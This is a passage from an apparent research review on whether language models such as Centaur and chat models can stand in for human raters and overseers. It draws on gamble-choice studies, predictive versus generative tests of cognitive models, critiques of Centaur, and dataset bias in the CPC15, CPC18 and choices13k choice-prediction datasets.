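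Newer reasoning models have the same problem, if anything more strongly. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, tested 20 models and 360 people on choices between gambles. The choices of the leading reasoning models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, correlated with the expected-value rule at 0.86 to 1. No leading model of any kind correlated with people above 0.42. The study used variations on only three pairs of gambles, chosen because people depart from the rule on them, so its figures aren't comparable with those of Liu and colleagues.

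A chat model without reasoning training doesn't solve this problem. Ge and colleagues found that such models were less rational and slightly more humanlike than reasoning models, but the order of the options and whether the gamble involved gains or losses swayed them more than they swayed people. Comparisons between versions of the same open model suggested that training in mathematical reasoning explained the difference between chat and reasoning models.

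Two other studies had similar findings. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that models using step-by-step thinking maximise expected gains unless instructed otherwise. *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games* (2025) compared how models and people judge board games. GPT-5's judgements were closer to game theory and further from people's than those of OpenAI's o3, and GPT-5 was harder to steer into judging like a novice.

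### Predicting a person and predicting a crowd

In the gambling study, step-by-step reasoning also raised the correlation between the forecasts of Meta's Llama-3-70B and human choices from 0.53 to 0.62, but it increased the average squared error from 0.114 to 0.163. The forecasts had become all-or-nothing, while people's choices were divided between the options.

Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, illustrate this with ten men of the same age who answer the same question on a scale from 0 to 2. Five answer 0, two answer 1 and three answer 2. One model predicts 1 for everybody. Another draws its answers at random in the true proportions. Working out the scores gives:

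| Model | Accuracy for individuals | Distance from the real distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Always predicts 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Draws from the true proportions | 0.54 | 0 |

Accuracy is defined as it was for the digital twins. The distance is the Wasserstein distance, which is how far the predicted answers would have to move, on average, to match the distribution of real ones, with the answer scale rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The model that always predicts 1 gets the better accuracy score, although only two of the ten men gave that answer. The other model matches the distribution of the men's answers exactly, but its predictions don't reflect which man gave which answer.

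Which kind of error is worse depends on the job. A developer predicting how one expert would rule on a case needs individual accuracy, but a developer estimating how many users would fall for a scam needs the distribution, since a model of the typical user could miss everyone who is unusually trusting. Training on ratings also depends on how raters split. If 70% of raters prefer answer A, the Bradley–Terry rule puts A ahead by ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85 points. If a surrogate picks A 95% of the time, A's lead grows to 2.94 points.

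Huang and colleagues ranked 20 models on both kinds of prediction:

| Model | Rank for individuals | Rank for distributions | Spread of answers (human = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1 | 3 | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2 | 1 | 0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 | 9 | 0.54 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4 | 11 | 0.63 |
| Centaur | 18 | 2 | 0.93 |

The spread is the standard deviation of the model's answers divided by that of people's answers. It was between about 50% and 70% for the chat models in the table. The digital twins' answers also varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Centaur's answers varied about as much as people's, but it was poor at predicting which person would give which answer, possibly because most of these tasks are unlike the experiments it was trained on.

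Fine-tuning a chat model on human responses can restore the spread of its answers. Kolluri and colleagues collected 2.9 million responses from 400,491 people in 210 social science experiments, trained chat models on 170 of the experiments and tested them on the other 40. Before this training, the distance between Qwen2.5-14B's answer distributions and the human ones was 0.205, no better than assuming that every answer was equally likely (0.203). Training cut the distance by 26%, to 0.151. GPT-4o's distance was 0.174, and the lowest achievable, given the chance variation in the human data, was about 0.125.

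The model's accuracy for individuals, however, fell from 72.9% to 69.5%. Much of that drop is the effect in the ten-man example, because the model no longer defaulted to safe answers near the middle. A different training method, which contrasted the answers of people with different backgrounds, raised accuracy to 74.0% but improved the distributions less, to 0.181.

Fine-tuning can sometimes avoid this conflict. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned two models on a mix of games, surveys and research abstracts, which improved scores for distributions by 46% to 63% and for individuals by 4% to 12%. But their training tasks closely matched the test tasks, which made prediction much easier than it would be for an unfamiliar experiment.

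A chat model can also be asked for the percentages directly, which takes less computation than having it act out one person after another. Hu and colleagues did this with chat models, and for base models they used the probabilities assigned to each answer. The chat-trained version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama outscored Centaur, which was built from the same base model, by 16.56 to 8.54. In *BehaviorBench*, where the distributions came from predictions of one person at a time, Centaur beat nearly every chat model. The tasks also differ, so this isn't a clean comparison, but the results suggest that chat models can predict human disagreement better when asked for percentages than when role-playing individuals.

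Chat models don't yet predict human responses well enough to play the human. The best one, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8 out of 100, and extra reasoning didn't help it. Chat training improved predictions by up to 40 points on questions where people mostly agreed, but the benefit shrank steadily as disagreement grew and eventually became a loss. For a question with two answers, the loss begins at a split of roughly 76 to 24, so a pair of chatbot answers that divides raters 60 to 40 would fall in the range where chat training makes predictions worse.

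### Should a model share human errors at all?

An assistant would be less useful if it panicked, held grudges or misjudged gambles. Someone who asks for help with an investment wants the better option, not the one people usually pick. A developer may have trained such habits away on purpose, and on this view the gap that Binz and colleagues measured is a sign that post-training works.

That is a good defence of assistants and judge models, but not of surrogates, because a surrogate with better judgement than real people makes a safety test understate the danger to those people. Developers also don't have to use the same model for both jobs.

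A more promising reply is that a model could predict errors without making them, as a good teacher can foresee pupils' mistakes. Shapira and colleagues take the chat models' success on one-shot games and lotteries as evidence that post-training changes which behaviour a model expresses, not its underlying knowledge. The results on asking for percentages fit that idea. But the models' forecasts of other people's choices about gambles were still far too rational, so asking for a forecast isn't enough by itself.

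It is less clear that developers who are willing to fine-tune should avoid chat models. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* started only from base models, citing the Psych-201 results. *HumanDec* (2026) compared two post-trained models with their base versions at predicting how people label images. The post-trained models predicted better at first, but their lead usually shrank after both versions were fine-tuned on human choices. How well a model predicts people before fine-tuning may therefore be a poor guide to how well it will do afterward.

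## Does accurate prediction show that a model behaves like a person?

Predicting a person's next choice is easier than behaving as that person would. Most of Centaur's results come from predictive tests, which give the model the volunteer's real earlier choices. A model standing in for a human rater or overseer often has no such record. In *Scientists Use A.I. to Mimic the Mind, Warts and All*, The New York Times quotes Russ Poldrack, a Stanford cognitive scientist who took no part in the work, as calling Centaur the first model to do all these tasks "in a way that's just like a human subject". Other researchers have since let Centaur play some games by itself, or hidden parts of the task from it, and its behavior often no longer resembled a person's.

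### How psychologists test a model of behaviour

The usual check is to compare several models' predictions, as Binz and colleagues did with Centaur, Llama and 14 specialised models. Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, point out that this shows only which of the chosen models fits best, and there are infinitely many others. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, criticise the Centaur comparison for including no rival model that used a cognitive architecture such as ACT-R or Soar, which are long-running attempts to simulate memory, learning and decision-making in a single program.

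A noise ceiling shows how much a model's predictions could still improve, but researchers rarely know where it is. Oh and Gobet, in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, suggest using fine-tuned language models to estimate it. If such a model predicts people much better than a psychologist's theory does, the theory is missing something. The estimate is only a lower bound on how predictable people are, since a better model might exist. Oh and Gobet also limit their claims for the method to experiments like those in the training data.

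Palminteri, Wyart and Koechlin (2017), in *The Importance of Falsification in Computational Cognitive Modeling*, argue that researchers should use generative tests, in which a model performs the task on its own, to decide whether to reject it. Before comparing models, researchers should name a behavioural effect that the experiment ought to reveal. They should then reject any model that can't produce the effect, however well it predicts behaviour. Palminteri and colleagues surveyed studies from leading journals and found that up to 82% of those that used computational models reported no simulations.

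A human surrogate would have to reproduce the effects seen in the job it takes over. If human raters favour longer answers by a certain margin, or become more lenient late in a shift, a batch of ratings that the surrogate produces on its own should show the same margin and the same drift.

A model can also fail a generative test by doing too well. Wilson and Collins simulate a learner that must pick the right action for each of three pictures but can't see the pictures. They then fit a model that can see the pictures to this blind learner's choices. The model gives those choices high probabilities, so it appears to fit well, but when it plays alone it does much better than the blind learner did. Similarly, a surrogate for a human overseer might predict most of the overseer's decisions and still, when working alone, catch problems that the overseer would have missed.

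### A rule that predicts well and can't adapt

Suppose a volunteer chooses between two slot machines 100 times. Machine A pays out 80% of the time and machine B 20%, until the odds swap without warning after trial 50. The volunteer plays A, notices the losses after the swap, and switches permanently to B on trial 56.

The rule "repeat the last choice" makes no forecast for this volunteer's first trial, but it predicts 98 of the 99 later choices correctly and misses only the switch. If the rule assigns a probability of 98/99 to repeating, each of the 98 repeats adds −ln(98/99), or 0.010, to the total NLL, and the switch adds −ln(1/99), or 4.595. The average per choice is 0.056, equivalent to giving every choice the volunteer made a probability of about 0.95. Guessing would average 0.693.

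The rule plays badly on its own because it ignores payouts. The strict version picks a machine at random and stays with it for all 100 trials. The version with probabilities changes machine about once in 99 choices, at moments unrelated to the odds, and in 60% of runs it doesn't change at all in the 50 trials after the swap. Both versions win 50 trials on average, the same as tossing a coin before every trial. The volunteer's choices would win 77 on average.

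The predictive test hides this failure because only the volunteer has to adapt. Once the volunteer switches to B, the rule uses B as the last choice and predicts correctly again.

Palminteri and colleagues demonstrated the problem by simulating a learner that did respond to rewards. The repetition rule predicted the learner's choices better than a rule that tends to stay after a win and switch after a loss. But when they ran each rule on its own, the repetition rule could not track the change in rewards. They compare the repetition rule to forecasting that tomorrow's weather will be like today's, which beats chance but can't simulate how the weather develops. Wilson and Collins note that if such a crude rule predicts better, the win-and-loss rule must be missing an important part of the behaviour.

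How much this matters depends on what the surrogate is for. Using hundreds of a person's ratings to predict how they would rate one more pair of answers resembles a predictive test. Simulating a user in a twenty-message conversation is much closer to a generative test, because each message builds on others that the model wrote. So is simulating an overseer who approves or stops a long series of actions, because an early lapse can change everything that follows.

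### Centaur playing alone

Namazova and colleagues applied both kinds of test to Centaur in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*. One of their three tasks was the slot-machine game just described, with the same odds and the same swap after trial 50. Centaur had trained on a similar game with several swaps.

Centaur predicted choices in this game better than Llama did. When it played alone, though, it adapted only weakly to the swap, and less convincingly than Llama. In some of the 32 runs, it chose the same machine on every trial after the first few, much like the repetition rule. In others, it chose each machine about half the time, as random guessing would.

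The comparison can't show that training on human choices made the model's own behaviour less human. The Llama models in this test were instruction-tuned, so they differed from Centaur in more than the training on Psych-101.

The test also involved no people. The models had to predict choices generated by a Rescorla–Wagner learner, the simple formula that the original study compared with Centaur. The scores therefore measure how well Centaur predicts that formula's choices. Centaur's failure to adapt is more informative, because earlier experiments have found that people and animals reverse their choices several trials after such a swap. The test can't show what share of real volunteers would also fail to adapt.

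The horizon task, which was in Centaur's training data, does have human data. Volunteers make four instructed choices between two machines, then either one or six free choices. Trying the less familiar machine to learn more about it can be worthwhile with six choices left, because there is time to use what one learns, but it is pointless with only one. People do explore more when they have six choices, and the task is designed to measure this difference.

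Centaur predicted people's choices about as well as the specialised model did. But when it made its own choices, it didn't reproduce the effect that having more choices left had on people, and it didn't improve over the six trials as they did. The predictive result comes from only six people, because Namazova and colleagues used the other 25 to fit the specialised model. The generative result is firmer because they ran the models on the games of all 31.

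Binz and colleagues had used the same task as evidence that Centaur behaves like people. Both findings can be true, because Binz and colleagues compared average winnings and the general tendency to explore, and a player could match people on both without exploring more when more choices remain. Their test of winnings was also lenient, since it counted scores as equivalent if they were within 3 points of each other, about one standard deviation of the human scores (2.9).

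Centaur did worst on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which was not in its training data. Volunteers sort cards by colour, shape or number without knowing which is the current rule. After each card they learn only whether to keep their rule or switch, and the rule changes from time to time. People do well overall, but they sometimes stick to an old rule after learning that it is wrong, or abandon a rule that is working. Centaur made many more errors of both kinds than people did. A specialised model with four parameters predicted people's choices better than Centaur and behaved more like people when it ran alone.

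The specialised model had an advantage, because Namazova and colleagues had fitted it to about 300 other students taking the same test, while Centaur had not been trained on that test. But a surrogate will also lack training on the task whenever a developer uses it for something new.

These errors are the opposite of the chat models' excessive rationality. Judging by the card test, Centaur might struggle with any change of rules. A developer who relied on it could design safeguards against a weakness that people don't have, leaving less attention for their actual weaknesses.

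### Does Centaur read the task?

A model can make correct predictions from the wrong information. Liu and Ding (2025) note in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* that "All above choices are correct" is often the right answer in reading tests, so language models trained on these tests learn to pick it even when it is wrong. Records of human choices contain similar clues, such as a tendency to repeat or alternate, and a model could use these clues while using little information about the task.

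Xie and Zhu (2025) raised this concern about Centaur in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, after separating the task description from the record of earlier choices. Centaur beat specialised models even without the task description. On other tasks, it did worse than the specialised models without the choice history.

Liu and Ding tested Centaur on the four tasks where it had matched people best: two about learning which options pay, one about judging from several cues, and one about learning which trees grow well in which garden. They altered the text in three ways:

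- **Without instructions.** They deleted the description of the task and kept the record of what the volunteer saw, chose and received.
- **Choices only.** They deleted everything except the marked choices.
- **Misleading instructions.** They replaced the description with an order to choose J every time, whatever the rest of the text contained.

Centaur still predicted people better than the specialised models on all four tasks when it was given no instructions or misleading ones, and it beat the untuned Llama on two of those tasks. When given only the earlier choices, it beat the specialised models on two tasks. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues and doesn't truly understand the instructions.

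The results don't support so strong a conclusion. Centaur predicted significantly better with the original text than with any of the altered versions, so it was using some of what Liu and Ding removed. They had also picked the tasks where Centaur's lead over the specialised models was largest, so its accuracy could fall a lot and still be higher than theirs.

Centaur's response to the misleading instruction is ambiguous too. Suppose a transcript opens with an instruction always to press J, but the volunteer then presses I, J, I and I. Anyone guessing the next key would conclude that the volunteer is ignoring the instruction. Binz and colleagues trained Centaur to make this kind of guess, so its failure to choose J every time could mean that it didn't process the instruction, or that it did and correctly discounted it.

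#### Removing the information piece by piece

Oh and Gobet looked at many more experiments and separated the parts of the text more finely. They fine-tuned their own models on Psych-101 and used eight of them for this test, with between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters. They measured how much of a model's advantage over guessing survived each change:

R = (ln k − NLL after the change) / (ln k − NLL with the full text)

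Here k is the number of possible answers, so ln k is the NLL of guessing uniformly. R is 1 if the change does no harm and 0 if the model ends up only as good as guessing. A negative R means the model has become worse than guessing.

The table gives the average R over 27 experiments. The last column converts these values, as an illustration, into NLLs for an invented two-option experiment in which the NLL is 0.450 for the model with the full text and 0.693 for guessing.

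| What the model reads | R | NLL in the invented example |
|---|---|---|
| The full text | 1.00 | 0.450 |
| Everything except the instructions | 0.84 | 0.489 |
| The layout of each trial, with the details masked | −0.12 | 0.722 |
| The earlier choices only | −0.26 | 0.756 |

Masking replaced details with generic phrases, such as "a shape" for what a volunteer saw and "some points" for what they won. In the last two conditions, the models also got a minimal description of which keys were available. Each step made predictions significantly worse, and the conditions ranked in the same order for all eight models. What people saw and the feedback they got accounted for 76% of the total drop in predictive performance, and the instructions for 12.5%.

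So in most experiments, choice history alone is not enough for these models. Oh and Gobet accept that Xie and Zhu's result holds for the two sequential tasks tested with choice history alone, but find that it doesn't hold on average.

A model with no useful information could still score 0 by assigning equal probability to every option. To score below 0, it has to make confident forecasts that turn out wrong, which is to be expected when the text is garbled in a way that its training did not include. The results therefore show what these models rely on, but not how much information a choice history contains. A model trained from the start on choices alone might well beat guessing, because people do repeat their choices.

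R can also take extreme values when the model had little advantage to begin with. If the model scores 0.643 with the full text of a two-option experiment and 0.793 after masking, R is −2, and a few such experiments could make an average negative. The ranking of the four conditions is more reliable than the exact averages because Oh and Gobet tested the differences with rank-based methods. But the ranking didn't hold in every experiment. Predictions got steadily worse across the four conditions in 18 of the 27 experiments, and four of the others showed a genuine reversal, in which removing more information improved predictions.

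Oh and Gobet also checked whether the order of earlier trials affects models' forecasts only when it should. In one experiment, 768 people picked the odd one out from sets of three objects. The sets were independent, so the order of the earlier ones should not affect a forecast. When they shuffled the earlier trials 50 times for each forecast, the fine-tuned models' probabilities barely changed. In another experiment, 1,295 people chose between money now and money later, and each offer depended on the previous answer. Order should therefore matter, and shuffling did change the forecasts.

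This is encouraging, though it covers only one experiment of each kind. A model that didn't use the earlier odd-one-out trials would also pass the first test. The odd-one-out task is more like rating chatbot answers, where each pair is usually separate from the last.

#### What survives, and why it matters for raters

The evidence supports the claim that Centaur-style models make little use of instructions, but not the broader claim that they ignore the task. Liu and Ding found that Centaur itself makes little use of instructions, and Oh and Gobet's models kept 84% of their advantage without any instructions.

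One innocent explanation is that the transcripts repeat much of what the instructions contain. After reading "You press J and get 40 points" a few times, a person could work out the game without having seen the rules, and might then predict the next choice almost as well as someone who had read everything.

Rating guidelines are different, because a pair of chatbot answers doesn't show what the company wants its raters to reward. Suppose raters have been choosing the more detailed answer, and the company then tells them to prefer the shorter one whenever both are correct. The new guideline reverses their choice on 20 of 100 pairs. A surrogate that follows past ratings and ignores the guideline would get those 20 wrong but still agree with people on the other 80. A developer who saw 80% agreement might not notice the problem, and the assistant would keep learning to write long answers.

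This is an inference from experiments with gardening games and slot machines, none of which involved rating guidelines. A developer could easily test it directly by giving two groups of human raters different guidelines for the same answers, then giving the surrogate each version and checking whether its ratings shift as much as the human ratings do.

The Centaur team does not appear to have published a formal reply to these criticisms. Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* reports that the team did not respond to questions about Liu and Ding's findings before the article was published. Binz and colleagues had anticipated part of the problem in the original paper, where they called generative testing a much stronger test and ran it on three tasks. But they still compared models by how well they predict in their later work on Psych-201.

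### Memory without limits

Bowers, Puebla and colleagues tested whether Centaur has human limits. In a test of short-term memory, it could recall up to 256 digits, whereas people commonly manage about seven. They could also prompt it to respond in one millisecond (O'Grady, 2025, *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind. Others are skeptical*, *Science*). *Centaur: A model without a theory* (Bowers, Puebla and colleagues, 2025) argues that the model lacks the most basic limits of human cognition and therefore behaves in wildly implausible ways when the task changes or the instructions are absurd.

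Both results follow from how language models work. A volunteer has to hold the digits in mind after they disappear, but Centaur's input still contains them, so it only has to copy them. Orr and colleagues say the underlying Llama model can take in so much text that it has, in effect, an unlimited working memory. Reaction times are also text to Centaur. Some Psych-101 transcripts include lines such as "press X in 381.0ms", and when the model produces a number like that, it is predicting the next piece of text, which has nothing to do with how long the model took.

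A defender of the model could fairly answer that nobody asks volunteers to remember 256 digits, so the training data had no examples of people failing at it. Bowers concludes from the same gap that the model can't be trusted beyond its training data.

Differences between a surrogate overseer and a human one would show up even in ordinary work. Someone reviewing a long computer program may have forgotten an early detail by the time they reach a line that contradicts it. A model with the whole program in its input doesn't have this problem unless training has taught it to imitate the forgetting. Human reviewers also get less careful when they are short of time. A surrogate has no sense of time pressure, so it would have to learn from examples how hurrying worsens people's judgement.

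Orr and colleagues also point out that nobody has given people the written versions of the experiments to find out whether they behave as the original volunteers did on a screen, in real time. This matters less for rating chatbot answers, since human raters read text too, than for overseeing an AI agent through a live display of what it is doing.

### Does a surrogate need a human-like mechanism?

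Many of Centaur's critics think its deeper problem is that it explains nothing. A theory of memory has to rule some things out. Orr and colleagues point out that no serious theory allows people to remember long lists better than short ones, or memories to become easier to recall as time passes. They call Centaur "not even wrong" because its training method would fit data showing either pattern as readily as it fits real behaviour, and because nobody could tell which idea about the mind had failed if Centaur predicted people badly.

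In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) warn against the "ascription fallacy" of assuming that a machine works like a person because it produces the same results. They also tested other language models on the two-step task, one of Centaur's successes. These models had no special training on the task and received only some retrieved information about its structure, yet they matched people's behaviour about as well as Centaur did. In some cases the difference was not statistically significant. A good match on that task is therefore weak evidence that a model works in a distinctively human way.

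A surrogate, however, doesn't have to explain anything. Namazova and colleagues compare it to AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Chemists find AlphaFold useful even though it doesn't model how proteins physically fold. By the same reasoning, a black box that reliably behaved like a person would be a good stand-in for one. They object that Centaur's behaviour isn't reliable enough.

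That seems right for a job whose conditions stay the same. If a surrogate has matched human ratings of customer-service replies across a large and varied sample, its inner workings hardly matter for rating more of them. They matter when conditions change, because a shared mechanism is a reason to expect two systems to keep agreeing in conditions where nobody has compared them. Bowers likens Centaur and the mind to a digital and an analogue clock, which can show the same time. Either is good enough for catching a train, but if one runs on mains electricity and the other on a spring, they will show different times after a power cut, and comparing them beforehand would not have revealed this.

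Without a shared mechanism, the evidence has to come from testing the surrogate's behaviour across the whole range of conditions in which a developer means to use it. The developer can adapt the procedure that Palminteri and colleagues recommend for cognitive models. The first step is to confirm that human raters show some effect, such as a preference for confident answers, and the second is to check whether the surrogate shows it when working alone. The developer should also test a rival that can't produce the effect, such as a rule that always prefers the longer answer. If the test doesn't distinguish the surrogate from that rule, it is too easy. Even then, as Wilson and Collins admit, no rule of thumb determines when a model is good enough.

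Orr and colleagues see practical uses for models like Centaur once their developers stop claiming to explain the mind. They recommend refining the predictions for a specific purpose, in settings where mistakes do little harm or where conditions are stable and the model doesn't have to extrapolate. Rating routine chatbot answers might qualify, but overseeing a powerful AI system would not, because the stakes are high and the most dangerous cases may be unlike anything in the training data.

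## What happens when the task differs from the training experiments?

A model that replaces a human rater would soon encounter tasks, people or materials unlike those in its training data (out-of-distribution cases). Very few researchers have tested cognition-trained models on ratings of any kind, so the best evidence on how their predictions transfer comes from studies of choices between gambles. For about a decade, researchers have trained models on one collection of gambles and tested them on another.

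### Two competitions to predict choices

In 2015 and 2018, psychologists held open competitions, known as CPC15 and CPC18, to predict how people choose between two gambles. *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2019) describes the second. Each volunteer read descriptions of two options and chose between them 25 times. They got no feedback on their first five choices, but after each later choice they saw what both options had paid. Entrants had to predict the share of people who would choose option B in each block of five choices.

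CPC18 entrants could train on 210 problems, including the 150 from CPC15. They had to submit working programs before the organisers published the 60 test problems, so nobody could adjust a model to fit them. But the test problems came from the same broad family as the earlier ones, and the volunteers were again mostly students at the same two Israeli universities, so little changed apart from the specific problems.

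### How BEAST predicts a choice

The organisers of both competitions published a version of a psychological model called BEAST (Best Estimate and Sampling Tools) for entrants to beat. It uses no machine learning. In this model, people estimate the difference between the options' expected values, with some error, and also imagine a few outcomes of each option. They imagine outcomes in four ways, three of them biased.

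Suppose option A pays 3 for certain and option B pays 32 with a probability of 0.1 and otherwise nothing. B's expected value is 3.2, which is 0.2 more than A's. Suppose also that a person imagines one outcome per option and that their error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3.5.

If the person imagines outcomes with their true probabilities, B pays nothing in 90% of cases and falls 3 behind A. Adding the 0.2 leaves B behind by 2.8, and the error reverses a gap of that size 21% of the time. In the other 10% of cases, B is 29 ahead and the person almost always chooses it. The probability of choosing B is therefore 0.9 × 0.21 + 0.1 × 1, or 0.29. The same calculation works for the other three ways:

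| How the person imagines outcomes | Imagined result for B compared with A | Probability of choosing B |
|---|---|---|
| With their true probabilities | 3 behind (90%) or 29 ahead (10%) | 0.29 |
| As if all outcomes were equally likely | 3 behind (50%) or 29 ahead (50%) | 0.61 |
| Only the worst outcome of each option | 3 behind | 0.21 |
| Only whether each outcome is a gain, with every gain counted as 32 | 32 behind (90%) or level (10%) | 0.05 |

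Someone who used each way equally often would choose B 29% of the time, even though B has the higher expected value. The full model averages over many simulated people, who differ in how large their errors are, how many outcomes they imagine and how often they use the biased ways. It also reduces their errors when one option is plainly better.

### What the competition showed

Nineteen of the 20 models entered in CPC18 used some psychological theory, and the one that didn't came 16th. The winner was a machine-learning program that took BEAST's predictions as an input, along with separate measures of the tendencies that BEAST combines.

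Plonsky and colleagues scored each model by its equivalent number of observations, the number of people whose average choice would predict the next person's choice about as well as the model does. The winner scored 23.7, the best entry without machine learning scored 22.7, and the entry without psychological theory scored 15.2. So for a new gamble of a familiar kind, the winning model predicted a person's choice about as well as the average choice of 24 other people would. If a surrogate rater did that well on new chatbot answers, it would save a developer a lot of money.

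Predicting individuals was much harder. In a separate contest, entrants predicted how each of 30 people would choose on five problems, given that person's choices on 25 others. None of the 12 entries beat simply predicting that each person would do what the average person had done on the same problem.

Individuals seem to have habits that BEAST misses. *How Many Mechanisms?* (Seror, 2026) tested whether CPC18 volunteers relied on a few simple rules, such as going by the most likely payoff. For 52.9% of them, choices were more concentrated on a few rules than BEAST would predict. But the study analyzed choices people had already made, and finding such habits afterwards is easier than using them to forecast what someone will do next.

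### Training a network on a theory first

Machine-learning models usually need more data than a psychology laboratory can collect. To get around this, Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues (2019), in *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions*, generated about 100,000 gambling problems like those in CPC15 and trained a neural network to reproduce BEAST's prediction for each one. They then continued training the network on the much smaller set of real human choices.

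The root mean squared error is roughly the typical gap between the predicted and actual percentage of people choosing an option. On CPC15's test problems, this error was 27 percentage points for a network trained only on the human data, 10 for BEAST, and 7 for the network that had first learned from BEAST.

Bourgin and colleagues also collected a far larger dataset, choices13k, through the online labour marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk. It contains 242,879 human judgements on 13,006 problems, with an average of 16 people per problem. When they used only 1% of its training data, first training the network on BEAST's predictions made up for some of the missing data, cutting the error from about 20 points to 13. When they used all of it, the advantage practically disappeared, and the networks with and without this extra training both had an error of 9.7 points.

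In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021) used the large choices13k dataset to search for better theories. They began with neural networks that had to follow the form of existing theories, then gradually removed the restrictions. The most flexible network predicted people's choices best. This suggested that, with enough data, a machine could learn how people choose between gambles without much help from psychologists.

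### Similar gambles, different people

If choices13k had taught a network how people in general choose, the network should also predict the choices in the smaller laboratory datasets. Thomas, Straub and colleagues (2024), in *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, found that it did so poorly. They trained several models on either CPC15 or choices13k and tested each one on both, and on the CPC18 problems in the same format. The table converts their results into percentage points of error on test problems:

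| Model | Trained on | CPC15 (laboratory) | CPC18 (laboratory) | choices13k (online) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEAST | – | 9.9 | 8.7 | 15.9 |
| Neural network | CPC15, after practice on BEAST | 7.3 | 8.0 | 16.6 |
| Neural network | choices13k | 13.9 | 15.4 | 11.4 |
| Random forest with psychological measures | CPC15 | 10.5 | 12.7 | 13.3 |
| Random forest with psychological measures | choices13k | 12.0 | 13.0 | 10.1 |

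A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees. Comparisons are safest within a column, because averages over 16 people are imprecise, which adds to every model's error on choices13k.

In the second row, the laboratory-trained network's error barely rose from CPC15 to CPC18, which had new problems but similar people in a similar setting. Its error more than doubled on choices13k, although Bourgin and colleagues had drawn those problems from the same family as CPC15's. That error was also well above the 11.4 points of the network trained on choices13k. Since new problems alone added little error, most of the increase on choices13k probably came from the change in people and setting.

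This is dataset bias, in which a model learns the peculiarities of one dataset along with more general patterns. It occurred even with choices13k, which has over 80 times as many problems as CPC15. The table also shows that performance on familiar data is a poor guide to transfer. On CPC15, the random forest did worse than the network trained on the same data, but it did better on choices13k.

#### What differed between the two groups

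Thomas and colleagues trained one network on each dataset and compared the networks' predictions for the same problems, because too few problems appear in both datasets to compare the two groups of people directly. The predictions differed most on problems where one option was clearly better.

The clearest cases are those where one option dominates the other, meaning that it offers at least as good a chance of reaching any given payoff, and a better chance of reaching some. For example, suppose option A pays $12, $14 or $96 with probabilities of 0.05, 0.05 and 0.9, and option B pays $12, $90 or $96 with probabilities of 0.1, 0.05 and 0.85. A is more likely to pay more than $12, equally likely to pay at least $90, and more likely to pay $96. In the laboratory, 84% to 100% of people chose the dominant option in nearly all such problems. Online, 62% to 97% did.

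Thomas and colleagues suspected that the online participants chose more randomly. They took the laboratory-trained network and added two kinds of noise. A share g of people guess, and the rest follow the network's prediction p with its log-odds multiplied by a factor f below 1, which pulls it towards 50%:

adjusted prediction = g × 0.5 + (1 − g) × sigmoid(f × ln(p / (1 − p))).

The best-fitting values for choices13k were g = 0.276 and f = 0.624. If the laboratory network predicts that 95% of people will choose an option, the log-odds of that prediction are 2.94. Multiplying them by 0.624 gives 1.84, which corresponds to 86%, and mixing in the guessers lowers the prediction to 76%. This adjustment cut the network's error on choices13k from 16.6 to 12.4 points, closing more than half of its gap with the networks trained on choices13k, but raised its error on CPC15 from 7.3 to 12.0.

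The good fit doesn't prove that a quarter of the online participants were guessing, because other differences could produce similar data. For example, Bourgin and colleagues paid online participants $0.75 plus a tenth of their winnings from one problem, while volunteers in the new CPC18 experiments earned about $11 on average for a 45-minute session. The online participants also made fewer choices on each problem. Since the people, pay and procedure changed together, these data can't show how much each mattered.

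A rating surrogate could easily have the same fault. A developer might train it on cheap ratings from online workers and then use it to replace carefully chosen experts, or the reverse. If the two groups differed only in the kind of noise that Thomas and colleagues describe, the surrogate would still pick the answer that most people prefer, because the adjustment never moves a prediction across 50%. But it would get the size of the majority wrong, and therefore how far a reward model scores the preferred answer above the other. The error would matter even more in a safety test that estimates how many users accept a bad offer.

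### Does theory make predictions more robust?

BEAST transferred badly to choices13k, with an error of 15.9 points, so basing a model on psychological theory does not protect it against a change of people. Theory may still be useful as one part of a model. The random forests in the table used measures from psychology, and they lost less accuracy than the networks when moved between datasets in either direction. But they also differed from the networks in other ways, so the measures may not be the reason.

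The winning CPC18 program, now known as BEAST-GB, is further evidence for combining behavioural theory with machine learning. In a short account of their later work, Plonsky and colleagues report that it outperforms deep learning on large datasets and generalises well across experimental contexts. The journal version, *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning* (2025), argues that theory can help even when data are plentiful and the theory does poorly alone. That is compatible with the dataset bias, because a program that takes BEAST's predictions as an input can learn where they go wrong if it has some data from the new setting.

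#### When words replace the numbers

All of these gambles had exact payoffs, and most had exact probabilities. In *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries*, Marantz and Plonsky (2025) tested how people choose between gambles described without numbers. A language model turned the payoffs in 1,000 problems into verbal descriptions, and an average of 31 people chose between the options in each problem. In one example, the first option offers 1 for certain, and the second offers 5 with a probability of 0.23 and otherwise 2. The second is obviously better when people can see the numbers. But the language model described the first as appealing for its consistency and the second as suited to risk-takers, which makes the first a reasonable choice.

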